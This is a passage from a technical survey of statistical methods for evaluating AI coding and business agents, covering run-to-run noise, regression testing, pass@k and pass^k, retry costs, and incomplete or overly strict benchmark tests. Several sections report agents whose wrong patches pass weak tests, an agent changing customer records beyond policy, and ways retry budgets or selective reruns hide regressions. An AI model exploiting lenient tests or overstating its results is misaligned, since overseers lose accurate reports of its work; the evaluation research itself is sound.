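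Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of chance. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over more runs reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions reduce it. A company can ignore data noise if it cares only about a fixed list of its own tasks, but not if it wants to know how the agent will do on similar work. Bjarnason and colleagues' formula covers only prediction noise, while drawing tasks at random also covers data noise.

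In most of the comparisons Wang examined, prediction noise was the larger of the two, so repeated runs are worthwhile. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming exercises, two models scoring near 50% would need to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator treated their scores as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

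### Testing a single task

To find out which tasks broke, a company can test them one at a time. Suppose the old version passed a task in 9 of 10 runs and the new version passed it in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test shows that this is weak evidence of a decline. If the versions were equally good, every arrangement of the 5 failures among the 20 runs would be equally likely. At least 4 failures land on the new version in about 15% of arrangements, and at least 4 land on the old one in another 15%, so the p-value is about 0.30.

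Ten runs per version can establish only large drops:

| Old version | New version | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.087 |
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.033 |
| 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.0007 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.00001 |

The difficulty grows when the evaluator tests every task. At a level of 0.05, 500 tests of unchanged tasks could produce up to 25 false alarms on average. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/500, the next with 0.05/499 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it makes real regressions much harder to detect. With ten runs per version, only a task that fell from ten passes to none could meet the first threshold of 0.0001, and with five runs per version no task could.

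The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Holm's because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tasks, rather than the chance of having any. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) uses it to compare pairs of models. With 500 tasks, the method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/500, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/500, and so on. It then flags every task up to the last one whose p-value is no greater than its threshold. If eight tasks had each fallen from ten passes to two, this method would flag all eight, while Holm's would flag none. A few false alarms are acceptable in a list of suspected regressions that somebody will check by hand.

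The same problem affects leaderboards, where every pair of agents is a separate comparison. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compared eight agents, which make 28 pairs, on 265 tasks. No two of the top four differed significantly, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

Choosing a few tasks in advance helps more than using a more sophisticated correction for multiple comparisons. If the company names 20 critical tasks before the test, Holm's first threshold is 0.0025, and a fall from ten passes to two is enough to meet it.

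### Changes that offset each other

McNemar's test and the bootstrap both test only the net change, so they miss changes that offset each other. Suppose the new version's chance of passing falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on 50 tasks and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 on 50 others. Both tests should show no net change, and more runs would only narrow the interval around zero.

An evaluator can detect such a change from the flips if they have also rerun the old version. Two runs of the same version would disagree on about 18 of these 100 tasks, because each task has a 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 chance of a flip in either direction. A run of the old version and one of the new would disagree on about 82. Liu and Han compared versions this way. A new scaffold flipped no more tasks than a rerun, so it probably changed little, while a new model flipped twice as many.

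Smaller offsetting changes are hard to detect. *More Programs or More Rolls?* (2026) simulated nine agent programs on 400 tasks, with two kinds of specialist, each better at different tasks. Choosing the right program for each task would have raised the score by 17.5 points. The paper's test detected this pattern in none of the simulations with three runs per task, about 0.7% of those with five, and all of those with ten. It missed most of the smaller patterns even with twenty runs per task.

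### Verdicts that can be inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) turns several of these methods into a testing tool. Ordinary software tests pass or fail, but AgentAssay can also return "inconclusive". Suppose a company requires a pass rate of at least 85% and its agent passes 90% of its runs. After 50 or 100 runs, the 95% interval extends below 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. After 200 runs, the interval's lower end is just above 85%, so the agent passes. To compare an agent with an older version, AgentAssay uses Fisher's test or a similar one. It also requires a minimum drop in the pass rate, so that a trivial decline doesn't block a release.

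The tool can save money by stopping early. It uses Abraham Wald's sequential test, which keeps a running total of the evidence. If a 90% pass rate is acceptable and 80% counts as a regression, each pass moves the total slightly towards "acceptable" and each failure moves it about six times as far towards "regressed". Testing ends when the total reaches either limit. At the error rates Bhardwaj uses, twenty straight passes or five straight failures from the start would end it. He calculates that the test needs about 52 runs on average if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%. Many more runs are needed if the number is fixed in advance. By his formula for comparing two versions, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 215 runs of each, more than the 100 he uses as his baseline.

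AgentAssay also condenses each trajectory into 14 numbers, such as the number of steps, the mix of tools and the cost, and tests whether their averages have shifted. Bhardwaj calls these numbers a behavioural fingerprint. The fingerprint contains far more information than a pass or a fail, so the test can detect a change after fewer runs.

The evaluation covered five models and three kinds of work, in 7,605 runs that cost $227. The pass rate was 100% throughout, so there was no regression to detect. Sequential testing stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, but that is how fast it stops in the easiest case, when an agent never fails. Fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes and pass rates detected none, but a faster or cheaper agent would also have a different fingerprint. Bhardwaj was still preparing the experiments with deliberately damaged agents. He also reports savings of 100%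 from analysing stored trajectories, but these cannot apply to a new version, which has no trajectories until somebody runs it.

### Reliable change in single questions

Clinical psychologists have a related problem when a patient's score changes after treatment and they want to know whether the change is larger than measurement error. They use the Reliable Change Index, which Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied to language models. Cacioli put 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro to each model ten times. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions, then

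index = (p₂ − p₁) / S.

S is the standard error of the difference, which Cacioli estimated from how well the two halves of a model's ten answers agreed across all questions. A question has changed reliably if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The score rose by 2.8 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, with 306 questions reliably improving and 254 reliably getting worse. For half of these 560 questions, the share of correct answers changed by at least 0.9, for example from ten out of ten to one out of ten. Chance cannot plausibly explain so many changes of that size. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the score rose by 1.6 points, and about a fifth of all questions changed reliably, split almost equally between improvements and declines.

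Cacioli also checked how well single answers at temperature 0 would have found the questions where results changed in the Llama update. Single answers missed 42% of these questions, and 25% of the changes they did show were not reliable. Sheng and Lu's counts of lost answers are based on single answers of this kind, so some of those losses may have been small shifts that happened to flip the answer, and the counts may have missed other real declines.

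However, the index too readily counts changes as reliable on uncertain questions. It uses one value of S for all 2,000 questions, which is small because most questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. For Llama, a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. If a model gets a question right half the time, its score will shift by at least that much between two sets of ten answers about 50% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Fisher's test gives p = 0.66 for a drop from six correct answers in ten to four.

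Cacioli shuffled the version labels and found that the Qwen losses were within the range that shuffling produced. The published limits match a shuffle that swaps each question's whole set of ten answers, which keeps the size of every change the same. Such a shuffle can show whether gains outnumber losses, but not whether questions changed more than they would by chance. The paper gives two conflicting sets of counts for Llama, and the results pass the check on only one of them. The large shifts are therefore better evidence than the totals. All the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered questions without tools.

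### Replaying recorded runs

Another approach removes chance instead of measuring it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every point at which a run could turn out differently, such as a call to the model or to a tool. Developers can later replay the run with the recorded replies. They can also choose some of these points to run live with new code and take the rest from the recording, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay.

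In one example, a customer wants to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent reads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The developers add a limit to the trading tool. To test it, they replay the model's mistaken request from the recording and run the tool live. The old tool makes the sale and the new one blocks it every time, with no new call to the model for the mistaken request.

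Chawla and Koul built six such incidents. In all six, their cut-point tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code, while full replays, which replayed every point including the tool, did not distinguish the two. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Cut-point tests caught 51, and full replays caught none. The cut-point tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. But each recording covers only one input, and 110 of the changes made no difference on that input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them.

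Twenty full replays gave identical results, as expected, because simple programs stood in for the models in all six incidents. Chronicle has not yet been shown to reproduce the long, branching runs of a real agent. Unlike the tests above, replaying the old model's replies checks only whether the code around the model still works, and gives no information about a new model. If the developers run the new model live, results can again vary by chance, so they need repeated runs.

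### Comparing two versions on a fixed budget

Suppose a company has 500 tasks and can do 3,000 runs to decide whether to replace its agent. A sensible plan is to use most of the runs to cover every task and the rest to recheck tasks that seem to have regressed.

1. Before running anything, write down the smallest drop that would matter, the critical tasks and the split of the budget. Dropping tasks to save money is risky without evidence from the same benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found that 15% of the tasks were enough to reproduce most conclusions on one benchmark, AppWorld, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%.

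2. Run each version twice on all 500 tasks, with the same scaffold and limits, and alternate between versions so that a server problem affects both. This takes 2,000 runs. If that is too expensive, repeat a random part of the tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, ran 880 coding tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. For the same number of runs, their intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than with runs picked at random, although they measured single models and not differences between versions.

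3. Test the net change with a bootstrap over tasks. At the median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, two runs per version can reliably detect a change of about 4 points on a fixed set of tasks. If the smallest drop that matters is 1 point, the budget is too small, and it is better to know this at the start.

4. Count the flips between the two runs of each version, then the flips between versions. In the invented 500-task benchmark, both numbers would be about 50 for an unchanged agent. If 20 of the certain tasks became impossible and 20 of the impossible ones became certain, the score would stay the same, but the flips between versions would rise to about 90.

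5. Spend the remaining 1,000 runs on 50 tasks, with ten new runs per version. Include the critical tasks and those that the old version passed twice and the new version failed twice. Chance alone would put about 6 tasks in the second group. Apply Fisher's test to the new runs only, with a correction for 50 tests. A task that falls from ten passes to two will then count as a regression.

6. Report each result as a regression, no regression of the size that matters, or inconclusive. An inconclusive result on a critical task is a reason to run more tests or keep the old version for that work.

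The new runs in step 5 must not replace the old results in the overall score. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), choosing what to compare after seeing the outcomes biases the comparison. If the evaluator reran only the unchanged agent's 25 chance losses and kept the new results, about half would become passes, and the score would rise by 2.5 points without any improvement in the agent.

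Some failures are serious enough to act on without a statistical test. If the new version deletes a customer's records in one run out of ten and the old version never did, Fisher's test will find no significant difference, but the company has good reason not to release the new version.

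## How repeated attempts raise the chance of a pass

An agent that passes a task in 30% of its runs has a 66% chance of passing it at least once in three. Repeated runs help evaluators measure how much results vary by chance, but they can also raise a score. Whether the higher score means a more useful agent depends on how the extra attempts were made and who chose which attempt to count.

### Three ways to retry

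Suppose an agent has to fix a function that misreads dates. There are three ways to give it five attempts:

- The evaluator starts five separate runs, grades all five patches with the hidden tests, and counts the task as passed if any patch passes.
- The scaffold starts five separate runs, and a checker that is also available in ordinary use picks one patch. The checker could be the project's existing tests or a second language model. The hidden tests grade only the chosen patch.
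- The agent makes a single run in which it edits the function, runs a test, reads the error and edits again, five times over. The hidden tests grade the final code.

A user of the agent can't copy the first method, because real work comes without hidden tests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval exercises with one sample each. With 100 samples per exercise, it solved 77.5% when the grading tests were used to choose the sample, but only 44.5% when the chosen sample was the one to which the model had given the highest average probability. Most of the 40-point gain therefore depended on having the grading tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labelling a result "oracle-assisted" if the hidden answer was used to decide whether to retry, because a deployed system also has to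 spend resources on making that decision.

Separate runs start from scratch, so a run can't learn from an earlier failure. Edits within a run can build on each other, and a leaderboard counts the whole sequence as one attempt. Some systems combine these methods. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a checker that ranks alternative next actions at selected points in a run. The checker raised the share of tasks that MiniMax-M2.7 resolved from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the cost.

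### pass@k and pass^k

The measure pass@k is the chance that an agent passes a task at least once in k separate runs, and pass^k is the chance that it passes in all k. Both are averaged over tasks. If the agent passes a task with probability p and the runs are independent, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. When k = 1, both averages equal the ordinary pass rate.

Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 for programs written from pseudocode, and Chen and colleagues introduced its now-standard estimator. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

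To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the passes, c. Then

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula subtracts the share of choices that contain only failures. The second gives the share that contain only passes. If 3 of 10 runs pass, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 for this task is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because three passes can't fill five places.

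Using the observed pass rate of 0.3 as p in 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give 83.2%. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k, and the matching shortcut for pass^k gives too high a value.

The best settings can also depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so a large set of them is more likely to include a correct one. An agent tuned for a high pass@100 may therefore do worse for someone who runs it once.

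### Two agents at 50%

Imagine that one agent always solves half of the tasks and never the other half, while another solves every task half the time.

| | Always solves half the tasks | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 96.9% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 3.1% |

The consistent agent gains nothing from retries, but a company can learn which tasks to give it. The erratic agent is very useful when someone can easily recognise a right answer, but nearly useless for work that has to succeed five times in a row.

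Real agents can differ almost as much. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly the same pass@1, 58.3% and 57.4%. Astra passed 231 tasks every time and 147 never, which leaves 129 in between. Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time and 31 never, leaving 408 in between. Its pass@20 was therefore much higher, at 93.9% against 71.0%, but it passed only 13.4% of the tasks in all 20 runs, against Astra's 45.6%. (Li and colleagues publish higher pass^20 figures, 17.6% and 46.9%, because they use the shortcut, which gives some credit for 19 passes out of 20.)

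Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. The table compares the same measures, calculated from these runs, with the values the formulas would give if every task were equally hard for the agent.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
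| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Both agents lie between the two invented extremes. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is the expected share of tasks on which five runs include both a pass and a failure. This share is 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2. The scaffold also affects how much repeated attempts help. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral-2 passed 35.4% of tasks in a single run but gained 24.9 percentage points from five attempts, the largest rise in the study.

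Two other benchmarks show similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet model attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

When some problems are much harder than others, retries help less than the average pass rate would suggest. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

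A high pass@k is also weak evidence of how well an agent could perform after further training. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that an agent can produce but doesn't produce consistently. Developers may take this gap as a reason to train the agent further, but pass@k neither predicts nor limits the agent's performance after training.

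### How false passes accumulate

Retries also give wrong solutions more chances to pass incomplete tests. If each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten wrong attempts will pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Suppose an agent always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per task, it also gets about 2 false passes, for a pass rate of about 62%. With up to ten attempts per task, it still solves only the same 60 tasks, but the false passes rise to about 16 and the pass rate to about 76%.

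This calculation assumes that every wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, which is the worst case for that average. If the 5% came instead from 2 tasks whose tests accept anything, and the other 38 had perfect tests, only 2 tasks would falsely pass even after ten attempts at each. Real tests probably fall between these two cases.

For a task that the agent sometimes solves, Iyengar's formula gives the chance that an accepted solution is right. If the checker accepts every right solution and a fraction f of the wrong ones, that chance is

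p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If the tests pass 5% of wrong solutions, a passing solution is correct 95% of the time when half of the agent's attempts at the task are correct, but only 17% of the time when 1% are. More attempts at the same task don't change these percentages. But the agent passes its easy tasks early, so later attempts mostly add passes on hard tasks, where passing solutions are more often wrong.

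Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan drew attention to this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying often enough. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the checker, and much larger test suites to determine which solutions were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those the checker accepted. For several models, even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

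They then gave each right solution a reward of 1 and each false pass a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even if computing cost nothing. The formula above helps explain this low limit. With f = 5% and a penalty of 4, an attempt is worth making only if p exceeds 4 × 0.05 × (1 − p), which requires p to be above about 17%. After several failures, a growing share of the remaining tasks have a p below that level.

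*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in mathematics. Human experts re-examined solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. They judged 28% to be false passes where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. Two language models that judged the solutions found at most about half as many false passes.

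Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. That share can be lower for a strong model because it makes fewer mistakes, even if the tests miss a larger fraction of them. Suppose the weak model is right in 100 of 1,000 attempts and the strong one in 900. At Iyengar's rates, the tests would accept about 14 wrong solutions from the weak model, which are 12% of its accepted solutions, and 31 from the strong one, which are 3%.

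A stricter checker can lower the pass rate. Iyengar examined stored runs of a 32-billion-parameter agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model as the checker. When the agent had only one run per task, submitting only patches the checker scored at least 0.5 reduced the pass rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches and there were no others to submit. Iyengar's planning method used no checker for one run, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

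Asking more judges has mixed results too. A third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems each received approval from at least six of eight judge models, so a majority vote would have accepted them. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine judge calls instead of one raised the share of right answers by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

### When trial and error is a skill

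Human programmers rarely write correct code on the first attempt. They run it, read the error and change something. Chen and colleagues defended pass@k partly because generating many samples and keeping one that passes roughly imitates this process. An evaluation that counted only first attempts would undervalue an agent that is good at finding its own mistakes.

Retries can also add little time. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports that when Coder-7B, a small coding model, worked on short exercises, four attempts brought 83% of the improvement that fifty did and took only 1.35 times as long as a single attempt. For an agent that fixes code on a separate copy of a project, with good tests and a person who reviews the result, a success on the fourth try is about as useful as one on the first.

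The argument holds only if someone can tell a right result from a wrong one without the hidden tests, a failed attempt has no lasting effects, and a success is worth the extra attempts. Yao and colleagues similarly regard pass@k as suitable for work such as programming, where good tests are available, and pass^k as suitable for work such as customer service.

The first two conditions fail in the business tasks of Li and colleagues. In one task, a customer asks for more time to make a $210 insurance payment. The records show that she has already had two such arrangements in twelve months, the maximum for her type of account, but the agent grants a third and closes the ticket. Every tool call succeeds, so nothing prompts the agent to try again. Across 12 models, 81% of failed runs ended normally after at least one action that changes records.

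A benchmark can discard the database and start the next attempt from a clean copy, but an insurer can't, because the customer already has her extension. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent left behind a change that it should not have made. Under pass@20, the task still counts as passed if one of the other runs succeeded, regardless of this damage.

A pass after retries is evidence of skill if the agent read an error and tested an explanation for it. If the agent changed the same line at random until a test passed, the result is a weak-process pass, which AgentLens tries to detect.

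### What extra attempts cost

In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) calculated the cost of retries for an agent that runs GPT-5 in the OpenHands scaffold, using four recorded runs on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent starts a task again from scratch after a failure and stops once it passes or reaches the limit.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks passed | Spending per task | Cost per passed task | Cost per pass added by the last attempt |
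|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The last column rises so steeply because the agent solves most of the easy tasks early, which leaves mostly hard ones for later attempts. Huang illustrates this with a benchmark where the agent solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. One attempt at each task solves 50% of them. Nine tenths of the failures are hard tasks, so retrying the failures once raises the total only to 59%. If the agent solved every task half the time, the retries would raise the total to 75% at the same cost, and the cost per passed task would not change.

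Even $10.14 is a low price for a fix that saves a developer an hour. But the benchmark's own tests decided when the agent should stop, so the result is oracle-assisted and leaves out the cost of checking. False passes also count as successes.

### How a larger retry budget hides a regression

Suppose an old version of an agent passed 66.1% of tasks with one attempt each. The new version performs like Huang's agent, and its developers allow it two attempts. If the old version also spent $0.42 per task, the comparison looks like this:

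| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 |
| Reported pass rate | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| Passed at the first attempt | 66.1% | 59.7% |
| Spending per task | $0.42 | $0.61 |
| Cost per passed task | $0.63 | $0.92 |

The reported pass rate in the second row is the same for both versions, which hides that the new version is 6.4 points worse at the first attempt and costs nearly 50% more per passed task.

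This also happens on single tasks. If the chance of passing falls from p to q, then k attempts hide the fall when 1 − (1 − q)^k is at least p. Three attempts are enough to hide a fall from 90% to 60%, four a fall to 50%, and seven a fall to 30%. A list of negative flips based on the best of several attempts would probably leave such tasks out. In contrast, pass^k makes the fall easier to see. When a task's pass rate falls from 90% to 60%, its pass^3 falls from 73% to 22%.

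To compare two versions fairly, an evaluator should give both the same limit on attempts and report pass@1, the score with retries, the average number of attempts used and the total cost. The evaluator should also state who or what decided when to stop retrying. SWE-VERIFIER does part of this by reporting the increase in cost beside each gain.

pass@k and pass^k are averages too, so gains on some tasks can still cancel losses on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares the number of successful runs on each task before and after a change, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes into account both the direction and the size of each difference. It can pick up a general drift from three successes to two that a best-of-three score would miss. Like McNemar's test, it can miss changes that offset each other.

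Even when both versions get the same number of runs, one can still retry more within each run. If the new version gets twice the token limit, it can make more edits and run more tests before it submits. This may make up for weaker first drafts, so that its pass@1 also stays level. The evaluator can notice the difference only by also reporting what happened inside the runs, such as how many tokens the agent used and how often it ran its tests.

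## How incomplete tests let wrong solutions pass

A wrong solution can pass if the tests leave out the case it gets wrong. An agent can then get worse while its pass rate stays level. Repeating runs or comparing results task by task won't reveal this, because both rely on the same incorrect verdicts.

### The arithmetic of grading errors

Let s be an agent's true success rate, the share of its runs that end in a right solution. Let t be the chance that the tests accept a right solution, and f the chance that they accept a wrong one. A share s·t of all runs is right and passes, and a share (1 − s)·f is wrong and passes anyway, so

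observed pass rate = s·t + (1 − s)·f.

With perfect tests, t is 1, f is 0 and the observed pass rate equals s. The following table shows a hypothetical upgrade evaluated on 100 tasks, with tests that accept every right solution but also some wrong ones.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions, all of which pass | 70 | 64 |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 36 |
| Share of wrong solutions that pass (f) | 10% | 25% |
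| False passes | 3 | 9 |
| **Observed pass rate** | **73%** | **73%** |

The new version solves six fewer tasks correctly but has six more false passes, so the total number of passes stays the same. A task that goes from a correct solution to a false pass counts as passed both times, so it never appears in a list of negative flips.

The value of f can rise even if the tests don't change, because it depends on the mistakes an agent makes. A patch with broken syntax fails almost any test, while a patch that fixes the reported case but doesn't handle a rarer one may pass. Iyengar's results on HumanEval fit this pattern, since the tests accepted a much larger fraction of GPT-4o's wrong solutions than of a weaker model's.

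Lenient tests make changes in the true solve rate, s, harder to detect even when f, the share of wrong solutions that pass, stays constant. The score changes by only t − f times the change in s, where t is the share of correct solutions that pass. With t = 1 and f = 0.25, a six-point decline in s lowers the score by 4.5 points. Detecting it takes almost twice as many runs as it would with f = 0, if the scores are equally noisy.

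Solving the formula for s gives

s = (observed pass rate − f) / (t − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. For agents, the evaluator has to measure t and f separately for each version. An evaluator who reused f = 0.10 from the old version would calculate (0.73 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 70%, for the new one and miss the decline.

### What the tests leave out

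The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests wanted to confirm that one fix worked, and had no reason to anticipate every way another fix could be wrong.

Yu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its `PolyFit` function, which fits a curve to data, needed to handle missing values. The benchmark's test uses data with values missing from both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then differed in length. The patch passed, but anyone whose data lacks only an x value will still get an error.

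A patch can also break behavior that the chosen tests don't check. In the mathematics library SymPy, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off wrongly triggered an error about imaginary coordinates. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch by an agent called CodeStory that skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the mistaken error, but the library then also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

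### How many passes are false

Wang and colleagues examined 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They ran all of each project's tests, not just the few test files that the benchmark's grader uses. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed tests that the human fix passes. Counting them as failures lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

They then used differential testing, which runs two programs on the same input and looks for different results. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch and the human fix, and asks it for tests that one passes and the other fails. It produced such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, because many issues leave details open. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were right, but they could not decide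 about the other 51. Extrapolating from the certain cases, they estimate that 11% of all passes were wrong and that this inflated scores by about 6 points. The real figure could be much higher if many of the undecided patches are also wrong.

UTBoost, Yu and colleagues' tool, uses a language model to write extra tests and compares how the human fix and the agent's patch do on them. The researchers reviewed the discrepancies and found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. They also found errors in the program that reads the test logs, which in one case had recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting both problems turned 345 passes into failures, 169 of them on SWE-bench Verified, and changed 18 ranks on the Lite leaderboard and 11 on the Verified one.

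In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly for gaps in the tests. Their system first adds tests for lines of code that are related to the human fix but that the existing tests never run. A language model then writes "mutants", plausible but wrong variants of the human fix that pass the original tests, and the system adds tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

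| Check | Passing patches examined | Share found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| All of the project's own tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff and manual review | 877 | about 11% (estimate) |
| SWE-ABS's added tests | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The estimates differ partly because a more thorough search finds more mistakes, and partly because the researchers used different definitions of a correct solution. In one SWE-ABS example, Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other types to text. They fail a stricter test that uses a non-text password. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so a developer could reasonably call these patches correct.

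If the SWE-ABS verdicts are right, f is large and differs between agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the runner-up's from 77.4% to 65.4%. If every patch that failed the original tests was wrong, those tests accepted 44% of the top agent's wrong solutions and 35% of the runner-up's. A company that switched from the runner-up to the top agent would have gained 1.4 points on the original score but lost 3.2 on the corrected score.

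### Tests that are too strict

Tests can also reject correct solutions, which lowers t. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified was mainly about this error. It covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that were not in the description. For instance, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution fails if it has no function with that name.

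OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so its audit was well suited to finding strict tests but likely to miss lenient ones. A task that every model passes because its tests check almost nothing would not have been in the sample.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched whole benchmarks for overly strict tests. They had two language models read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged the tasks where both models judged that some would fail, which were 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. When checked on tasks where it was already known whether the tests were too strict, the method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

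Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests on SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, enough to raise the scores of leading agents by up to 12 points. Some of the patches that passed were probably wrong, because when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed too.

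Like f, t can vary between agents. An agent that has seen the human fix in training can supply details that the description leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which is not an explicit requirement in the description. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history.

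The two kinds of error can also partly cancel out in the pass rate. Suppose 80% of solutions are right (s), and the tests pass 85% of right solutions (t) and 40% of wrong ones (f). The observed pass rate is then 76%, close to the true 80%, even though 12 right solutions fail and 8 wrong ones pass in every 100 runs.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

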